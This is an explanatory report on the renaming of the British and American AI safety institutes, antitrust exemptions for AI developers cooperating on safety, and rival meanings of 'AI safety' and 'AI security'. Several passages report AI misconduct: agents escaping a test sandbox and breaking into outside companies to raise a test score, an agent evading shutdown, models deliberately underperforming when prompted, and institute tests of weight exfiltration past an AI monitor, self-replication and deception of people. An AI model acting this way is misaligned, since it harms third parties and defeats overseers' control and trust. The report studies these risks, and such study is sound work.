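# The Renaming of AI Safety Institutes and the Search for a Lasting Legal Definition of "AI Safety"

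## Background: names, remits and legal definitions

AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced AI models and publish their findings about the risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two around the end of 2023. A government can rename such an office with a press release, and neither of these two still has "safety" in its name. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the American one was on its third name.

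Legislators have to choose statutory terms that will last. The *Sherman Act*, the basic U.S. law against agreements that suppress competition, dates from July 1890, and courts still decide cases on its phrase "restraint of trade". The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would let rival AI developers cooperate against any "covered artificial intelligence security risk". If it passes, the meaning of that phrase will determine which cooperation is lawful, and judges may have to apply it long after the officials who favoured it have left office.

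The institutes' staff test models, often before release, and publish their methods and findings. The British institute has tracked how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. On cyber capabilities it put the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The institutes have little legal power, and neither can forbid a company to release a model. A 2026 US executive order asked developers for a "voluntary" 30-day government review before release. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models that year, it used export controls, which stayed in force for 18 days.

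### Why antitrust law reaches safety agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes illegal every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade between the states or with foreign countries. A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Read literally, the section would outlaw most commerce, since any contract restricts the people who sign it. Courts therefore ask whether a restraint is unreasonable.

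*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts ordinarily treat deals between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves. The plaintiff must prove that the competitors made the deal but not that it did any harm, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, a long factual inquiry in which they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, and defendants' lawyers nearly always prefer it because they can at least argue that the agreement did some good.

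Companies restrict output when they agree to make or sell less than each would if it decided alone. Buyers then pay more or go without, much as they would if the sellers had fixed the price. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court called such restrictions "paradigmatic" examples of what Congress meant to prohibit.

An AI developer's output includes new models, so an agreement to delay releasing them for safety reasons can raise antitrust problems. Suppose several companies have each built a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and each would prefer to give it only to trusted defenders for the first few months. A company that waits alone loses customers to rivals that do not. Its delay may also achieve nothing, because foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training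 a new model on the old one's answers, and they need access to only one of the comparable models. The delay works if all the companies join. But a promise among competitors to hold back their best products is, on its face, a promise to restrict output, and the Just Security article accepts that a court might condemn it per se.

Felstead tests the point on a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and on similar ones. Other developers stop too when they learn of the failure, and everybody resumes once adequate precautions are in place. Whether this breaks the law depends heavily on what leads the developers to stop. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that pauses by its own decision, even under public pressure, commits no offence. Nor does a company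 that pauses because a statute or regulation requires it.

If the developers sign a contract promising one another to pause, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat it as a per se violation. He is less sure about an arrangement in which each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one of them fails. One company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, but the auditor's independence might support an argument for the rule of reason, by analogy with the football case. The Court applied that standard there because sports teams must agree on some rules if there is to be a game to sell. Even under that standard, though, the Court struck down the football restrictions.

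Even under the rule of reason, a safety benefit may not justify an agreement, because the inquiry concerns competition, not safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that it had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety gains against competitive harm at all.

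The question has already reached a court. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly said they agreed the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the exchange was an illegal pact that makes their subscriptions worth less. The alleged pact is the weak point of their case, because publicly approving a rival's idea falls short of committing to carry it out, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone does not establish a conspiracy. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*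 (2026), dated 8 November, reports the filing but no ruling. Even a weak suit costs money to defend, though, and the subscribers did not need a government agency's permission to bring it.

### What an antitrust exemption does

An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule that a specified kind of conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce federal antitrust law. Private plaintiffs bring most of the suits and can ordinarily recover three times their losses. An exemption bars claims by all of these parties under federal law, and under state law as well if Congress so provides.

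Agency guidance is weaker because it only explains how enforcers intend to use their discretion. Judges may find it persuasive in cases brought by others, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes, but they need not follow it. Some statutes give partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. However, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. That exclusion covers a coordinated pause. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guidance for companies considering such a pause, also describes the existing protection as partial.

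Before the bill, Representative Bob Latta offered a version of the exemption in the House. Under this version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, "It shall not be considered a violation of any provision of the antitrust laws" for two or more non-federal entities to exchange information or assistance about a covered artificial intelligence security risk, in good faith and exclusively for a covered security purpose. The scope of this protection depends largely on how "covered artificial intelligence security risk" is defined. Two developers could discuss the danger of a model helping somebody make a biological weapon without fear of a suit only if the definition covers that danger. Otherwise, the conversation would carry the usual legal risk of dealings between competitors. If the definition is too loose, however, companies could describe a commercially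 convenient delay as a safety measure.

Many antitrust specialists do not want Congress to write an exemption. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's collection opposed one, though many would welcome guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

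Supporters answer that companies act on what their lawyers fear, which may go well beyond what a court would eventually hold. The Just Security article, written by people who drafted their own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, cites testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He said that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. However, OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September 2026 that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk.

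The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Talking about a technical danger is fairly safe under existing law, while the Mondaq article treats release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as legally riskier topics. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for joint delays, but these are also the agreements most like a cartel's, so a vague definition would do the most damage there.

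### Label, remit and operative definition

When a government changes its vocabulary, it may be changing a label, a remit or an operative definition. A label is the name by which people know an office, a law or a legal category. An office's remit is the work that the government tells it to do and that it in fact does. An operative definition is the statutory wording that determines which conduct or risks a law covers, whatever the label. An office can get a new label and keep its remit, or keep its label while its staff move to quite different work. A statute's label can also change while its operative definition stays the same.

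In *Rosa's Law* (2010), an example from outside AI, the U.S. Congress replaced the long-used term "mental retardation", which many people had come to hear as an insult, with "intellectual disability" in ten federal statutes on education, health and disability. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 111-244*, the American Psychiatric Association and the federal health department already used the new term.

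Congress took care to adopt a kinder term without changing anything else, so a child who qualified for special schooling before the president signed the law still qualified afterwards. One clause gives the new term the same meaning as the old one for every programme and every qualification for a programme. Another states that the amendments are not intended to change "the coverage, eligibility, rights, responsibilities, or definitions" in the provisions they amend. Until agencies rewrote their regulations, a third clause treated the old words in them as the new ones.

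A press release that renames an office contains no clauses like these, so the only way to learn whether the remit has changed is to look at the office's work. An executive order of September 2026 falls between the two cases. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents other than statutes. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, for now, the order defines the new term as the technologies that the statutory definition of AI already covers. The order also gives officials 60 days to develop a possible replacement definition. The president could change the label in agency paperwork at once, but changing the words of the statute would take an act of Congress.

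### Four tests of a lasting term

To outlast the government that chose it, a statutory term must remain usable under later governments, cover the same things over time, leave officials no room to stretch its meaning, and still fit new technology.

Usability is about whether people are willing to use a word, apart from what the word covers. "Mental retardation" still had a workable legal meaning when Congress had to amend ten statutes because people no longer wanted to say it. That change in attitude took decades, whereas the British institute dropped "safety" from its name after about fifteen months. When a word becomes associated with the other political party, officials may stop issuing guidance that uses it, companies may hesitate to rely on it in public, and laws that use it become an easy target for repeal by a later Congress.

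It matters that the term "AI safety" keeps covering the same conduct, because private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring antitrust claims for damages. An agreement that developers make under one administration can therefore come before a judge under the next. If agencies or courts have come to read the term more narrowly by then, companies could owe damages for conduct that their lawyers had correctly cleared.

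Officials can read a term broadly to shelter companies they like, or narrowly to expose companies they don't. The expert who raised the *Professional Engineers* case warned that once authorities excuse a restraint for one reason unrelated to competition, they will be asked to accept others, depending on the social and economic objectives of the day. The same expert feared that short-term politics would drive whatever Congress enacted, which is a reason to settle as much as possible in the text and leave less to later interpretation.

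The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how hard it is to write a legal definition that covers new technology. The law gives legal protection to companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. Eleven years after Congress passed it, its supporters disagree about whether its central term still fits. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the wording already covers research that AI developers might share, but would not rely on that argument. The Just Security article says that the wording does not cover current risks.

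It is hard to keep legal coverage constant while also adapting it to new technology. Some of the Chamber's experts prefer guidance to a statute because guidance is easy to revise when the technology changes, but it is just as easy to withdraw. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and companies lost whatever reassurance the guidelines had given. The Sherman Act's own phrase has fit everything from railways to chatbot subscriptions because judges work out its meaning case by case. An exemption cannot be that open-ended, because companies want one so that they know whether their conduct is legal before they act.

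## What people have meant by "AI safety" and "AI security"

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. It focused on misuse of the most capable models and failures to control them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it also mentioned disinformation, fairness, bias and privacy. The governments could all agree on "safety" because the word covered everything from an engineered pandemic to an unfair decision about a job. Courts would have more trouble with such a broad term because they would have to decide which of those harms rival companies may work on together.

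### Five uses of "AI safety"

Researchers who work on advanced AI often use "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents and loss of control. In an accident, a system behaves in a way that its developers and operators did not intend. Loss of control means they can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Either can happen without anyone intending harm. Much of the research concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

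Preventing catastrophic misuse is a different task, because the system does what its user wants. Someone deliberately uses it to kill many people or do damage on a similar scale, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks". Developers can reduce this danger by training models to refuse certain requests and by checking who their customers are, but neither measure does much about a system that acts on its own.

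Some people also count social harms as safety problems, including discriminatory decisions, misinformation and intrusions on privacy. These harms spread through a society without any single disaster. Britain's institute originally worked on them alongside weapons and loss of control. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reports that the institute invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on biased systems in transport and the emergency services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations were already "well-established", which is the main argument for giving them priority over catastrophes that have not happened.

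For parents, and for legislators who regulate online services, safety often means protecting children and other users from the product itself. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 uses the word this way when it requires platforms to keep children away from material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Most people would call a chatbot unsafe if it persuaded one teenager to hurt herself, even if it caused no catastrophe and discriminated against no group.

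Some critics regard "AI safety" as a cover for censorship, and accuse officials or companies of labeling lawful speech as harmful in order to suppress it. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes European-style regulation as "speech-limiting". The accusation is strongest against work on misinformation, where somebody must decide which claims are false, and very weak against work on nerve agents.

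### Two uses of "AI security"

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers, who may tamper with a model's training data, hijack an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) or steal the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief therefore avoids the cost of training and can retrain the model to answer requests the developer had taught it to refuse. Cybersecurity engineers tend to use the term this way because their work already consists of guarding valuable files and machines.

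"AI security" can also mean protecting the public from people who use AI to harm them, whether through biological weapons or through fraud and other crimes that fall far short of catastrophe. When the British government renamed its institute, it created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

A company can succeed at protecting its AI system from attackers and fail at protecting the public from the system, or the reverse. For example, a developer could guard its model weights perfectly while its chatbot teaches any customer to break into a bank.

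Politicians often use "security" to mean "national security", so it matters who the attacker is. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, The American Bazaar reported. A criminal gang could steal the same technology, but that theft fits less easily into this meaning of "security".

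### Eight cases

The table applies each meaning to eight cases. "Arguable" means that the answer depends on further facts or on a disputed reading. In the censorship column, "Yes" means that the critics' accusation arises.

| Case | Accident or loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | Social harm | Harm to children or users | Cover for censorship | Attack on an AI system | Attack using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
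| A model helps someone make a bioweapon | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A foreign state steals model weights | No | Arguable | No | No | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Criminals with no state link steal model weights | No | Arguable | No | No | No | Yes | Arguable |
| An agent evades shutdown | Yes | No | No | No | No | Arguable | No |
| A hiring system discriminates | Arguable | No | Yes | No | Arguable | No | No |
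| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deepfakes mislead voters in an election | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Arguable |
| A model's answers have a political slant | Arguable | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Safety and security overlap most in the case of bioweapons. Whether officials see the danger as catastrophic misuse or as an attack using AI, they would run the same test of whether the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a weapon. A government can therefore rename an office that does this work without changing the work.

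The agent that evades shutdown is harder to fit under "security" because there is no attacker. One could call the episode an attack by the agent on the systems meant to contain it, much like a dishonest employee disabling the alarms. But a judge might well read "attack" as something only people do.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and no human had told them to attack anyone. The incident was both a break-in at Hugging Face and a failure of control at OpenAI. A statute that defines the risk by its result, such as unauthorised access to a computer, would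 cover it, but one that requires a hostile person or government probably would not.

The two thefts get the same answers in every column. A law would treat them differently only if its drafters had national security in mind and limited the term to foreign governments. That limit would be awkward in practice, because victims often don't know at first who stole the weights, and a criminal gang can sell them to a foreign state soon afterward.

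The hiring system, the self-harm chatbot and the slanted answers fall outside both uses of "security". The hiring system is only arguably an accident, since a model trained on a company's past decisions may accurately reproduce the prejudice in them. The chatbot is a clearer accident because its developer never wanted it to encourage self-harm. The election deepfakes might count as an attack using AI if a foreign intelligence service made them. If a domestic campaign made them, they would raise a question about political speech, and the critics' worry about censorship would be much stronger.

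If Congress wrote "security" where it meant "safety" in all its senses, the law would no longer cover those three cases and might not cover the runaway agent. It would, however, clearly cover the two thefts, which are safety problems only if the thief goes on to misuse the model. So neither word is simply narrower than the other.

### Vance's speech and the "woke AI" order

Vance gave his speech on 11 February 2025, three weeks into his term, at the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", the theme at Bletchley. He then set out four aims for the United States: to keep its technology the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, protect workers, and keep AI free of "ideological bias" and out of the hands of censors (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added, "The AI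 future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

He told the audience that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", according to RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He complained that European rules made American companies police "so-called misinformation", but he also said that stopping a predator from preying on a child was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government disliked. He still accepted protecting children and preventing theft as safety concerns, and his main target was government policing of opinion.

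The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government renamed its institute the same week and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI". The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), does not contain the word "safety". It allows federal agencies to buy only those large language models that developers have built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily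 see them.

Trump gave examples of the problem, including an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. He called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", although safety researchers generally use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival.

The order applies more narrowly than its language suggests. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products, and he allowed exceptions for national security systems. Vendors can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. A vendor that breaks its contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay to remove the model. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance for agencies. It issued the guidance on 11 December, about three weeks late, according to *OMB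 Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025).

Trump's order shows how governments can use the same term, "bias", for opposite concerns. When the British institute studied bias, it was concerned with AI that reinforces prejudice in society. Trump's order is aimed largely at developers who adjust their models to counteract prejudice. Both governments would object to a hiring system that rejects people because of their race, since the order itself condemns discrimination by race or sex. But they would disagree about a developer who changes a model to produce more diverse results.

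Suppose Congress had let AI companies cooperate against "harmful bias" in 2023, and several developers had then agreed on a common method for making their models' answers more diverse. Two years later, the government would have had grounds to call that method itself harmful bias. The statute's wording would be the same, but officials and perhaps judges would read it differently, and the companies could not count on protection for their agreement.

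### The international network drops "safety"

The institutes' international network also changed its name. Members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and declared that they aimed "to advance AI safety".

In early December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, alongside a major AI research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute announced the change on Monday 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), and the government published its own page a day later. Ministers presented the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities,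 and Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name.

The new name describes a method. Hardly any government objects to measurement, so the name should survive elections better than the old one did. But it doesn't specify what the members are measuring or why. That is acceptable for a scientific network, which can decide its agenda at each meeting. The members later met in Seoul and continued compiling best practice for evaluations, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. A statute must be more specific, because a company can't tell from the word "measurement" whether it may lawfully share information about a risk.

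Most countries with an institute kept "safety" in its name. When the network dropped the word from its own name, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore still had an AI Safety Institute, and Australia had announced a new one about two weeks earlier. France's institute uses *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. Among the members, only Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from an institute's name. The word had become awkward for the American and British governments, but that does not show that it had lost its meaning elsewhere.

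### Old concerns return in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were asking for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

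The signers made the request because the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. This is a concern about control, although the request uses neither "safety" nor "security". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signers the day after publication and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. By 2 August there were 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast after the break-ins that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

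Two months later the White House used the word "safety" again. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term the same day. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

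The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The signatories make each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and promise four layers of controls. The first is internal controls "to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". These controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The other layers are an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees them all.

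These words return to two of the older uses of "AI safety". "Alignment" and unintended hacking belong to the control of AI systems, and the biological and chemical threats belong to catastrophic misuse. None of the four layers mentions bias, misinformation or children, but the phrase "areas like" leaves room for other dangers.

The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also lets each company choose its own auditor and testing methods, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". To do so, a legislator would have to define "alignment" and decide which areas "areas like" covers.

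One of the promises raises the antitrust problem directly. The companies, several of which sell competing models, agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not protect them from a private lawsuit. A standard for testing models probably carries modest legal risk, but if a standard kept some models off the market, a plaintiff could describe it as an agreement to restrict output.

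OpenAI has since proposed something closer to such a restriction. Its November statement called for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers having to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The company wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to make the first one depend on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want the other companies to agree to such limits.

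A joint limit on capability would restrict competition more directly than a delayed release, because no participant could sell a better model until that model passed the agreed test. The limit would also mainly guard against a system escaping human control, which may involve no attacker, so companies could rely on an exemption for "security" risks only if Congress had defined "security" to include that danger.

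## How the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

The British government gave one office four names in 22 months. The office began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ministers gave it £100 million and modelled it on the country's COVID-19 vaccines taskforce, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. As well as safety, ministers wanted a "sovereign" British capability in AI, and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair.

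By the autumn the office had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the industry's word for the most capable models. On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit ended, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the safety research and testing, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The remit therefore shrank considerably when "safety" entered the name. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, overlooked this change when it wrote at the time, in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, that the office's purpose had been the same under all three names.

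The Labour government gave the institute its fourth name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

### What ministers put in, took out and kept

Kyle explained the change in the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He did so again in two documents dated 24 February, a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

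The main addition was the criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and on ways to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. The institute also partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the two bodies would assess AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities", which could help somebody cure a disease or make a weapon. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

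Some of this predated the renaming. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the previous government's founding paper for the institute, had already promised to draw on defence and national security expertise and to examine open-source models.

Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. He told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and its work on AI assurance, which is about adopting the technology responsibly.

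Loss of human control remained part of the institute's work, although the press release mentioned weapons, cyber-attacks and crime but no danger from a system acting on its own. Meyer concluded that day that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on loss of control. Ten days later, in his written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He called the institute "critical" to dealing with that possibility. On 11 March the institute published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

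The new name also conflicted with the government's own definitions. The founding paper had defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from malicious attackers. Under those definitions, an AI Security Institute would protect models from hackers but would not deal with chemical weapons or fraud. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the public from people who use AI to do harm, but none of his three documents contains a new definition. The mismatch caused no trouble because the old definitions had no legal force, but in a statute it could have decided a court case.

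### Whether the remit changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". When critics complained about bias, a spokesperson for his department said, "Bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

The spokesperson was right about freedom of speech, which does not appear among the tasks in the founding paper. The claim about bias is hard to defend, because one of the paper's four priorities for early testing was societal impacts, which included "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised on launch day to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

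However, bias had faded from the institute's plans well before February 2025. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms. By February 2024 she was no longer going to be a research director, and Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that the two sides would "find other ways of collaborating". His report still listed societal impacts as one of four areas for testing, but he described this area as how talking to AI systems affects people and which tasks people use the systems for, and he did not mention bias.

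In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results. According to its *Fourth progress report*, they covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, and so left out societal impacts.

The table compares the founding paper and Hogarth's report with *Our Research Agenda*, the institute's first research agenda as the AI Security Institute. The agenda was out by 6 May 2025, when the trade association techUK (2025) summarised it.

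| Subject | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Cybercrime only | Not listed | Yes, with its own team |
| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | In general terms | Yes, as a separate area |
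| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a separate area |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Bias is the only subject in the first column that is missing from the last, and it is already missing from the second. Meyer read the renaming as part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump. The timing supports this reading, since Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign the Paris declaration. But Hogarth's report came out under a Conservative government, almost a year before Trump returned to office. American politics may therefore explain why ministers announced that they were dropping bias, but it cannot explain why the institute had already stopped listing it. Between the report and the renaming, the institute still invited outside researchers to apply for grants on bias.

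The May 2025 agenda covers much more than what most people would call security. The societal team, new that year, was to track how people and businesses adopt AI and the large-scale risks that follow, including overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and instability when many AI agents trade or communicate with one another. The human influence team was already studying whether users form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. In one of its experiments, people and AI players play a guessing game by text, in which a "detective" has to work out the gender of another player, who may have been told to lie. The researchers use the results to measure how well a model can deceive people and read their intentions.

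The new work on crime was more conventional. Institute staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without its auditors noticing. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded them to produce a large set, ran them on several models, and used another model to sort the replies into refusals, unsubstantial answers and substantial help. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and single requests. The tests also measured only whether a model would comply, not how much its answer would help a criminal.

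Work on control also continued. The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. In one task, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, and it fails if an AI monitor notices.

In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has separate chapters on loss of control and societal impacts. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from 5% for 2023 models to 60% for 2025 models. Models could also deliberately underperform on a test when researchers prompted them to. The institute had no evidence that models did either spontaneously. The replication tasks were simplified, so the figures show growing ability under test conditions but are weak evidence of what a model would do in the wild.

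By 2026 the example research areas on the AI Security Institute's website included alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as well as cyber misuse. The people were also much the same. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher whom Hogarth had recruited from Google DeepMind in early 2024, was chief scientist. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who had joined at the same time to lead the societal work, was still research director.

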